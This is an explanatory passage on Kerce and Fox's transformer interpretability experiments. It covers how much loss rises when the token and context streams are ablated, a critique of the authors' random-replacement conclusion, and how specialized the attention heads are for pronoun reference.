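Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Attention and the feed-forward networks can each read both streams, so the split restricts where each one writes but not what information it uses. Kerce and Fox also state that replacing the token stream with random word vectors did more damage than removing it. By their own figures, though, the replacement raised the loss by 28%, less than the 36% from removal, so this experiment does not support their conclusion that the stream's exact content matters more than its presence.

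The attention heads provide some evidence of specialization. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly to the person or thing a pronoun referred to. In the model with no mixing in attention, one head did so 48% of the time, while in the unrestricted model several heads each did so 25–30% of the time. A head that stands out is easier to find and study. But this one still attended most strongly to something else more than half the time, so "finds what pronouns refer to" doesn't fully describe what it does.
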